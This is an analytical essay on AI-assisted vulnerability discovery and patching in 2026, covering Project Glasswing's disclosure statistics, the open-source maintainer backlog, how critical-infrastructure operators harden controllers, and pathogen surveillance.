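On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave twelve launch partners, itself included, access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organisations got access at the same time, and roughly 150 more in June. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found over ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one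 version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find two versions before.

Daybreak, OpenAI's tiered programme for vetted defenders, works on a similar principle. OpenAI had already launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. Outsiders can check Glasswing more easily than Daybreak because Anthropic publishes running totals and named its launch partners.

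In August Anthropic widened access in a different way. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that enterprise customers can now have a successor model, Mythos 5, scan their code and send them its findings, but they can't use the model directly. The findings are most of what a firm needs to repair its own software, and the arrangement is much less useful to someone who wants to attack other people's.

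### What changed at the firms with early access

Anthropic's totals don't show what the same firms would have found without the model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a single-author preprint, tries to estimate this from public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the Glasswing firms' disclosures from before the launch to after it and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. The result is the effect of access if disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

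The estimate is 0.784 in natural logarithms, a factor of about 2.2. This implies that the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or some 36 more per firm per month. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. Flaws that automatic tests can't confirm rose about as much as flaws they can. The same analysis with a mock launch date a year earlier shows no effect.

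Mosk also used a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China, and the two groups give rather different results:

| What Mosk measured at Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40%, weaker evidence |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
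| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few cases to estimate | No significant change |

(The starting percentages differ because the comparisons cover different months.)

Both groups have limitations. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over two fifths of the Chinese firms' flaws, and Chinese law restricts what vendors and researchers may publish. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened disclosure around the launch and found none. Adding Russian firms hardly changes the result, but this offers little reassurance because the nine firms contribute only ten flaws.

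The 26 non-Chinese firms are more like Microsoft and Google, but the comparison with them has to stop in May, before Anthropic gave more organisations access. Most of the rise in disclosures came after that. Some of the 26 may also have had the model already. Cloudflare, which is in Mosk's comparison group, apparently did, since Anthropic's May update describes it as having found 2,000 bugs under Glasswing. Including firms that had the model would make the measured effect too small.

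Cloudflare disclosed no flaws in April and May, according to Mosk's data. Presumably most of the flaws it found were in systems it runs itself, which it can repair without telling anybody. So disclosure counts may understate how many flaws a firm has fixed, and they don't measure how many remain.

It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to Mythos Preview. Two months before Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public, though not to Chinese firms. When Mosk allows for a separate jump from that date, the estimated effect of the restricted model falls from 120% to about 60%. This adjustment may be too large, because the Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Still, the drop suggests that a party without special access could get part of the benefit from publicly available models. Stenberg reached a similar view from experience around the same time.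 @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026) reports that cURL had merged 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months thanks to other AI tools, and that he saw no evidence that Mythos found especially advanced problems.

The extra discoveries don't seem to have slowed repairs. Mosk tested this with flaws that outsiders had reported to vendors through the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. But vendors were slow even before the launch, when only 28% of the Glasswing firms' flaws in that sample had a fix within 90 days. The test covers only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, whereas partners had reported finding ten thousand serious flaws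 after one month, so many flaws may still be undisclosed and waiting for a fix.

Firms outside the programme probably benefited somewhat too. Many independent researchers earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend, since these researchers' Glasswing reports were already declining during 2025. But if Mosk is right, a firm that uses AI on its own code also frees outside experts to examine other firms' code.

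### Fewer exploited flaws, or just more flaws?

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, a drop of about two thirds. This is the result most likely to make headlines, but it could have occurred even if no attacks were prevented.

Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws in one period and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If firms disclose 2,200 flaws in the next period and attackers again exploit 14, the share falls to 0.64%. When the number exploited stays the same, multiplying disclosures by some factor divides the share by that factor, so disclosures would have to grow 2.8-fold to lower the share from 1.4% to 0.5%.

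Mosk acknowledges this and calls the falling share "dilution". Of the Glasswing firms' flaws disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, would also fall almost automatically, because flaws that a firm finds by scanning its code rather than by noticing an attack add to the total but are hardly ever zero-days.

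The flat number is still informative. Mosk finds no sign that thousands of extra disclosures gave attackers thousands of new targets, which was a reasonable fear because publishing a flaw tells attackers about it. The number of flaws with public exploit code did rise roughly in line with disclosures, so the added flaws weren't all useless to attackers, but they weren't visibly attacked in the first three months.

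The estimates are too imprecise to support much stronger conclusions. For exploitation within three months, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. This is consistent with Mosk's statement that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. But for attacks that began only after a flaw became public, which disclosure might cause, the interval runs from a fall of almost 80% to nearly a tripling. The comparison includes only two months of publications after the launch, April and May.

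The extra fixes achieved little if attackers would never have discovered those flaws. But if attackers would eventually have discovered and used just 1% of the 470 extra flaws fixed each month, the firms have been preventing nearly five exploited flaws a month, not far below the 6.5 observed. Today's figures would be the same in either case. Attackers prepared most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before Glasswing began, so any reduction should appear with a delay. With only about four zero-days a month at these firms, even a large reduction would be hard to see at first.

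### The open-source backlog

Anthropic has also been running its models over open-source software, which anybody may use and which volunteers often maintain. Here the public record follows each finding further, and it looks much worse. The dashboard gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
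| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched upstream | 629 | 1.7% |

Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 went out after an outside firm had reviewed the finding. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, often because maintainers had asked for every finding. The security firms have also confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they have reported. Maintainers already know about some of those, but Anthropic says many others are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

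The 1.7% figure is the share of all candidates that were fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone checked it, so 1.7% is not the share of flaws that were fixed. A fairer figure is 12.4%, or 629 of the 5,087 candidates reported, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about.

That is an improvement on June, when the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or about 6%. But many more flaws have been reported since, so the number without a known fix has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

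VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, far fewer than the dashboard's 629. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Glasswing since April. He counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings. The dashboard's total also includes flaws whose details are still secret. Anthropic names the project and describes the flaw only when the disclosure window closes, so the ledger may still list a newly patched flaw as disclosed rather than fixed.

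Delay alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Two months earlier, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November most of those 421 should have been past the usual 45 days, yet the ledger showed only 15 more fixes. Anthropic's policy also allows extensions and wider exceptions, as Garrity pointed out in June in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. Garrity also suspects that the ledger contains errors. The published definitions aren't enough to tell how much each of these contributes.

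The true number is more likely near 629 than 217. Garrity's search of wider records found 442 CVE entries that he could attribute to Anthropic, and such entries usually appear with a fix. Anthropic also thinks its count misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Press coverage has made the figures harder to follow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that maintainers had received 4,866 of 5,276 validated findings and calls this "almost 13%". The correct share is 92%, and the 13% comes from dividing by all 37,966 candidates. The article also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of the candidates, when the correct figure is 0.57%.

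Garrity's stronger criticisms concern quality. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. He also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so those reports wasted effort. His argument about duplicates is weaker. He takes the roughly 1,650 entries marked as duplicates to mean that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic defines duplicates as two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. These entries reflect untidy record-keeping and don't show that outsiders are finding flaws before Anthropic does.

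Outsiders can't check most of this directly. Soon after the May update, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that something about the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this by listing each finding with a hash, a short code computed from the finding's full description. Anybody can recompute the code when the description is published. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the description since it computed the hash, but doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious.

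### Forty-five reports in one email

By October Anthropic had decided that human review was slowing it down, and it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's findings directly to maintainers who sign up. Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid.

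cURL joined at the end of October. On 5 November it received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, as many as its team used to receive in about three months. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
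| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

(VulnCheck's article gives an earlier tally, from when the team had handled only 34 of the reports.)

Of the scanner's reports, 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability. These figures are mostly consistent with the 94% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirm. Those firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers won't fix it because no attacker could reach it, and the scanner's reports had had no human review. cURL has also been raising its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. About 43% of ordinary reports earlier in 2026 turned out to be just a bug, compared with 80% of the scanner's. Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports are of high quality but label far too many things as vulnerabilities.

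cURL isn't a typical project, as it is among the most heavily tested programs of its kind. A Mythos scan in May had claimed five vulnerabilities in it, of which the team confirmed one. But its maintainers have also had much more from AI than these two batches. In June cURL fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release, one of them more than 25 years old, and Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek* says that AI tools from several organisations had found most of them. Later in the year Anthropic found a high-severity flaw, which was the reason Stenberg gave in his weekly email for joining the scanner in the first place. One flaw like that may be worth a good many trivial reports, at least until the trivial ones take up all the time.

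Maintainers of other projects have been happier with the reports they received. The encryption library wolfSSL received 74 reports, of which only two were false and five got CVE numbers, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit that an engineer could run immediately.

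The scan took up the cURL maintainers' time. They spread the reports over several days, complained that each was much too long, and two weeks later still had eleven bugs to fix. Most were problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg says cURL may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor. But leaving might not stop the reports. He accepts that if cURL hadn't asked for the scan, someone else with a capable model would probably have reported the same flaws separately. An attacker could also have found them without reporting them.

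### Can AI write the fix as well?

If models could also write reliable patches, much of the backlog might disappear. But a patch is harder to check than a flaw. One input that crashes the program proves that a flaw exists, while a good patch has to handle every input without breaking anything users rely on. For the program that copied text into 32 bytes, a patch might reject only text of exactly 40 bytes. That patch would stop the crash in the report and pass a test built only from the report, but text of 41 bytes would still crash the program.

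The evidence from cURL is mixed. Several of the scanner's reports included a proposed patch, and some of these were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix herself. In the only report that was completely wrong, the model got the issue backwards. Its patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report described, and a project that accepted AI patches automatically would have installed it. Anthropic warns in the scanner's terms that a proposed patch may break the code, and it limits its liability to $1,000.

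Companies appear to get more out of such patches. Anthropic says that in the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, customers used its Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on the November dashboard. Anthropic sells the tool, and its figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether the patches worked. The comparison still offers some support for the companies' advantage, because the open-source programme had the stronger model and several more months.

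### Why a company gains more than a volunteer

Anthropic attributes the difference to enterprises fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company that scans its own software also employs the people who do every later step. Its engineers know what the code is supposed to do, so they can dismiss a false report quickly. They can give the model their test suite and reject patches that fail it. If reports pile up, a manager can temporarily move people from new features to security, and the company has a commercial reason to do so because its customers would blame it for a break-in.

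A volunteer project has little of this. Its maintainers may have other jobs, and nobody can order them to spend an evening reading about a crash that no user has seen. By May several had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports. A serious flaw from Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. From September to November, the dashboard's count of patches rose by about 100 a month. At that rate the reported flaws still without a fix would take more than three years to clear, even if no new ones arrived. (Some of them will turn out not to need a fix, so this is only a rough guide.)

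OSS Scanner doesn't remove this difference. Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time for more. That is sensible, because a flood of unchecked findings would hurt a project that is already behind, but it means the projects with the fewest people get the least help. Companies include some of those projects in the software they sell, so a firm can repair every flaw in its own code and still ship an open-source component whose only maintainer hasn't read the flaw reports emailed to her.

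That firm can act on this without a rival's consent, either by writing the patch itself and offering it to the project or by paying someone to maintain the component. Outside money has so far gone mostly into running models. When Glasswing began, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits but only $4 million in cash donations to groups that work on open-source security. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits. Credits can help with sorting reports and drafting patches as well as finding more flaws, but they can't be used to pay maintainers.

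A state can also do some of the shared work. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, validate findings and prioritize fixes across open-source software and critical infrastructure. Katie Moussouris of the security consultancy Luta Security responded with the headline "All that Glitters is Not Patched". If the clearinghouse removes duplicates and false reports before they reach maintainers, it will save them a lot of time, but they will still have to write or check each fix and release it.

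## Can a country harden its infrastructure by itself?

Operators of essential services are among the slowest to install upstream fixes. Power stations, waterworks, hospitals and factories depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. A common kind is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that might start a pump when a tank runs low. The state owns few of these machines, and their owners often have good reasons not to change a working controller.

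### Why operators leave known flaws open

An office computer can restart overnight to install a fix, but a controller that doses chlorine into drinking water may have to run all night. Restarting the controller in the middle of a process risks interrupting the service, as David Sequino of the security company OmniTrust points out in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*. Operators therefore tend to save fixes for a planned shutdown, which may be months away.

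Many of these machines are also very old. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that some have run for decades and that operators can't easily replace them or, in some cases, even separate them from the rest of the network. Often no fix is available. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that 26% of the advisories it reviewed for 2025 offered neither a patch nor another remedy. Udinmwen (2026) reports a higher figure for American water equipment in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*.

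AI could make unsupported software a bigger problem for infrastructure operators. Leo Simonovich, who works for the supplier Siemens Energy, expects that as models find more flaws, suppliers will secure their current products and drop older ones, leaving operators with a "glut of unsupported software" (POWER, *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*).

Staffing is another constraint. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security company iCounter describes a Midwestern water utility where one IT person looks after everything from email to the PLCs. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them small.

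Most OT flaws don't need an urgent patch. According to Dragos' *Launched*, 3% of the flaws it assessed in 2025 called for immediate action, 71% could wait for maintenance or another protective measure, and 27% weren't worth fixing. A utility that patches twice a year could be fairly safe if it knew which flaws were in the 3%. The official severity scores may not identify them reliably, since Dragos also found that a quarter of the scores were wrong.

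### How long installation takes

Most measurements of patching cover ordinary business computers along with everything else, and they differ by a factor of ten. For the 2026 edition of its yearly report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives figures for individual machines from the security company Qualys, which supplied data for Verizon's report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* summarises a third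 estimate, which the credit-rating agency Moody's published on 19 October.

| Estimate | Period of the data | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon: exploited flaws, fully patched | November 2024 to October 2025 | Detection | Median 43 days, up from 32 |
| Qualys: one exploited flaw on one machine | 2025 | Detection | Median 9 days |
| Qualys: the same, as a share still open | 2025 | CISA's listing of the flaw | 35% open after 28 days |
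| Moody's: exploited flaws | Two years to February 2026 | Public disclosure | Median 87 days |
| Moody's: flaws with no known exploitation | Two years to February 2026 | Public disclosure | Median 107 days |

The figures of nine days and 43 days can both be right. Suppose a firm has 20 machines with the same flaw and fixes them with a half-life of nine days. The typical machine is fixed in nine days, but the median time until all 20 are fixed is about 44 days. Verizon's median also presumably covers only the repairs that organisations finished, since they finished fewer than half. Moody's 87 days are counted from an earlier point, disclosure, when a firm may not yet know that it has the flawed software.

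Three months is the more useful figure for thinking about a head start, because attackers can also begin work at disclosure. It matches one of the illustrative half-lives used earlier, at which a fifth of machines are still exposed when attackers catch up after seven months. And attackers working from a published patch can be much faster than that. A research team that used Claude Code on a fix for Drupal, a system for running websites, had a working exploit 51 minutes after publication, according to SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*. (A human had to help when the model got stuck.)

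Abbasi reports that organisations closed more exploited flaws in 2025 than ever before, so the slowdown isn't due to a lack of effort. But the same report says the number of machine-and-flaw pairs needing attention grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Qualys, which sells software to automate this work, concludes that only automation will be enough, but the numbers are worrying even if one doubts that conclusion. AI-assisted discovery can't explain much of the growth, because the data predate the surge in such discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The Moody's data also end before Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. Nobody seems to have good measurements yet of how installation times changed after that.

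### Rewriting code so that whole classes of flaw disappear

Some defences protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. The five most common weaknesses on CISA's list include reading or writing past the end of a block of memory and using memory after the program has released it. The smart-card flaw described earlier, in which 40 bytes went into a 32-byte space, was an example of writing past the end. In languages such as C, programmers have to avoid these mistakes themselves.

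Memory-safe languages are designed to prevent memory errors. In Rust, the compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use it after release. The running program checks that each access stays within bounds and halts if one doesn't. A halted controller is still a problem for a waterworks, though a smaller one than a controller controlled by an intruder. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safe languages and left most of the old code unchanged.

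Rewriting old code used to cost too much, but AI may be changing that. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, used AI to port 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A team working by hand would have taken far longer.

The result is impressive, but a utility shouldn't expect to match it. Rust lets a programmer mark passages as "unsafe", which relaxes some of the compiler's checks there, and a close translation from a language with manual memory management is likely to need many of them. Passing the old tests shows that the new program behaves like the old one only on the inputs those tests cover. Bun also relies on a large JavaScript engine in C++, which a port of the Zig code leaves unchanged. Sumner also knew the program extremely well, and Anthropic, which sells coding models, had bought Bun in 2025.

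In most cases, only the manufacturer of a 20-year-old PLC has its source code, so neither the utility nor the state can immediately use an AI model to rewrite it. The manufacturer may have few tests left and no staff who remember the code. Once a new version exists, each operator still has to stop the machine to install it.

### Proving that code does what it should

Formal verification goes further than a safe language. Engineers write a specification, which states mathematically what the program must do, and then prove that the code satisfies it. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. For the smart-card software, the specification might require that the program never writes more than 32 bytes into that space, whatever text it receives. A proof would establish this for text of every length, not just the lengths engineers had tested, such as 40 or 41 bytes.

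The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer apart from each other. Its developers proved about 8,700 lines of C correct in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work. DARPA later used it in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of the onboard computer. They couldn't break out into the parts that flew the aircraft.

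At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving half a million lines correct would take well over a thousand person-years, so engineers usually prove a small core and rely on it to contain everything else. AI could help a lot by drafting proofs. The checker rejects any proof that is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model. This makes an AI-written proof much easier to check than an AI-written patch.

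People still have to write the specification, and it can be wrong or incomplete. For example, a controller might be proven to open a valve only when an authorised operator asks. If an intruder logs in with the operator's password, the controller will open the valve and the proof will still be valid.

### Taking controllers off the internet

Stolen and default passwords matter a great deal in practice. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, Patrick Miller reviews the attacks of 2026 and concludes that devices attackers could reach were a bigger problem than unpatched ones. He cites the scanning company Censys, which counted 134,000 industrial control hosts exposed to the internet. CISA said on 30 November that new AI attack tools had increased the speed and scale of attacks but hadn't changed the tactics or the vulnerabilities. Miller's firm advises utilities on this problem, but his argument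 doesn't depend on trusting him, because a controller that outsiders can't reach is harder to attack whatever flaws it has.

Network separation puts the controllers on their own network, with no direct route to the internet and a single gateway to the office network that admits only approved connections. In the strictest version, a one-way link sends readings out and lets nothing in. The gateway also gives defenders a good place to watch for intruders, and AI attackers have so far been easy to notice. In one case that Miller cites from Google, an agent checked its permissions 27 times in 23 seconds, which no human would do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI attackers to get stealthier.

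Separation can start before a fix exists, so it helps during the weeks or months when an operator can't patch. In the summer of 2026 an attacker used an automated workflow to break into print-management software at 395 organisations, but a firewall that filtered web traffic stopped at least one attempt even though the flaw was still there, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*.

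Evidence from utilities is thinner. Between 2025 and 2026, an intruder used Claude and GPT models to look for a way from a Mexican water utility's office network into its control systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attempt failed but doesn't give a reason, so the case isn't evidence that separating the two networks works.

To harden its systems, a utility first has to find every connection. Udinmwen reports that contractors may have put most of the exposed American water controllers online without the utilities realising. AI can probably help by comparing network diagrams with actual traffic. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that finding every exposed device, rebuilding remote access and checking each controller can take days or weeks. He was speaking after attackers hit more than 30 Minnesota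 water systems over two days in July, locking operators out. Some towns told residents to boil their water, though it kept flowing.

### Running by hand

The last defence is to prepare to keep operating after the others have failed. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme of guidance for infrastructure operators. CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict the internet, telephones and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to the operational technology (OT) network. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, operators should prepare to work in isolation "for weeks to months" and practise replacing equipment or switching to manual control in case isolation fails.

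In a SANS Institute survey that The IT Nerd cites, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), based on responses from more than 330 industrial security professionals, found that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within a day but often took weeks to recover.

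Disconnecting a modern plant can also break it. A power company may use control software that runs in the cloud, or a program that won't start until it has contacted the manufacturer's licence server. POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* lists such dependencies and suggests that many utilities are far from what CISA wants. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) describes a July guide from CISA and allied agencies, which recommends building dedicated isolation points into operational technology so that operators can cut connections cleanly. Isolation may cut off whoever is directing an intruder already inside, but it doesn't remove the intruder.

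Hand-operated valves are attractive because AI makes little difference to them. An attacker with a better model can't hack them any more easily. But the plant needs staff who can run it without screens, and somebody has to pay for spare parts that may sit in a warehouse for 20 years. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and a new one can take well over a year to arrive, so a country that wants spares has to buy them before a crisis.

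Plans also need testing. Matthew Rogers, an industrial control expert at CISA, said in September that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Hospitals can start with a free self-assessment, mentioned in TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*, to check whether they could keep treating patients during a computer outage.

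### Getting thousands of owners to act

A government can quickly adopt all these measures as policy. It then has to get private companies and small towns to carry them out, and it has more power over some of them than others.

| Programme | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US: CISA's directive 26-04 (June 2026) | Fix the most dangerous exposed flaws within three days; let minor ones wait | Federal agencies |
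| US: CI Fortify (May 2026) | Plan and practise isolation and recovery | Nobody; it is guidance |
| EU: NIS2 directive | Manage cyber risk and report serious incidents | Medium and large operators in energy, water, health and other sectors |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Supply security updates through a product's support period | Makers and sellers of digital products in the EU |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (introduced November 2025) | Extend existing security duties | Data centres, IT service providers and critical suppliers |
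| China: 2021 rules on critical information infrastructure | Test security at least once a year | Operators that the authorities designate |

The American directive shows how limited a national government's direct authority over infrastructure can be. CISA can order a federal agency to patch within days (CISA, 2026), but it cannot order a local water utility to do the same. When the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement within the year.

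Europe relies more on law. NIS2 lets regulators fine operators, but a fine won't provide a security team for a town that can't afford one. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with unsupported products, a problem no utility can solve on its own. However, the Act's main duties apply only from December 2027, and they do little for controllers that a plant installed in 2005.

The remaining options are subsidy and procurement. Watters wants direct funding, shared detection tools and regional teams, so that each small utility doesn't have to build its own security programme. CISA offers free assessments under CI Fortify, but the regional offices that carry them out have lost staff to layoffs and retirements. The administration has approved 329 new hires for the agency, but Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency is rolling back some of its services for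 infrastructure. Procurement costs less than subsidy. A state that buys for its own hospitals and military bases can require long-term support, safe programming languages and equipment that works offline, and suppliers may then sell the same products to everyone else.

If 900 of 1,000 water systems take their controllers off the internet, the people they serve are safer, even if attackers turn to the other 100. Partial adoption helps much less with DNA screening. An electricity grid falls in between, because a failure at one company can spread to its neighbours.

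### What a country can't harden from inside

A failure in one country's infrastructure can spread to another's. The blackout of April 2025, which wasn't a cyberattack, began in Spain and spread to Portugal. Links to France and Morocco then helped Spain restore power, so cutting them in advance would have made recovery harder.

Imported equipment creates a different dependence. In August 2026 five American agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, which a German company makes. The United States can tell its utilities to disconnect them, but it can't write the manufacturer's fix. A hospital that keeps its records with a foreign cloud provider depends on that provider in the same way. The attack on print-management software reached 48 countries, most of which presumably had no say in how its maker wrote or tested the code.

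A large market has some influence over foreign suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, including Chinese and American manufacturers, and the EU doesn't need their governments' consent. A small country can't count on suppliers changing a product for it, but it can keep spares and local copies of its data, and choose whom to depend on. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania switched from the electricity system they shared with Russia to continental Europe's. They needed the Europeans' agreement to do this, but not Russia's.

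## Can one country detect a pandemic early without others' cooperation?

A government can look for new pathogens in its own hospitals, sewers and airports without other countries' cooperation. How early it finds one depends on where it looks, how much it spends, and whether the country where the outbreak began tells anyone. Disease can still arrive through a country's links with other countries, and no country can cut those links for long.

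### From a sample to an alarm

Hospitals notice an outbreak when several patients have the same unexplained illness. This works if the disease makes people badly ill within days, but not if it spreads unnoticed for years, as HIV did. Wastewater testing also covers people who feel well or don't see a doctor, because they still shed viruses into the sewers. At airports, health agencies can swab arriving travellers, collect toilet waste from aircraft or filter the air in terminals.

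Laboratories test most of these samples with PCR, which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. *Metagenomics*, an article from the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, compares this to pressing Ctrl-F in a document. PCR is quick and cheap, but it finds only the sequence it was designed to detect, and a small mutation in that sequence can make the test miss it. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. Wastewater tests detected one before doctors reported it but missed the other, a foreign genotype that had caused about 5 to 10% of American cases the year before.

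Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require choosing which pathogen to look for in advance. A machine reads a huge number of short genetic fragments from everything in the sample, and software compares these "reads" with databases of known genomes. If a read matches a dangerous pathogen, the software raises an alert. A new virus usually resembles its relatives in places, so reads that look like a coronavirus but match no known one are also worth checking. *NAO Updates January 2025* (2025), from the Nucleic Acid Observatory (now SecureBio Detection), describes another tool, growth detection, which tracks how abundant each virus is over time. A rising sequence may just be seasonal flu, so somebody still has to check it.

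To find engineered pathogens, the software looks for chimeras, which are reads that partly match one organism and partly match another. It then uses overlapping reads from the sample to extend the sequence in both directions, which shows what the suspicious join belongs to. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports one real detection, an engineered cytomegalovirus that turned out to come from harmless vaccine research nearby. The method would probably miss a pathogen engineered by changing single letters of its genome, because those changes leave no joins.

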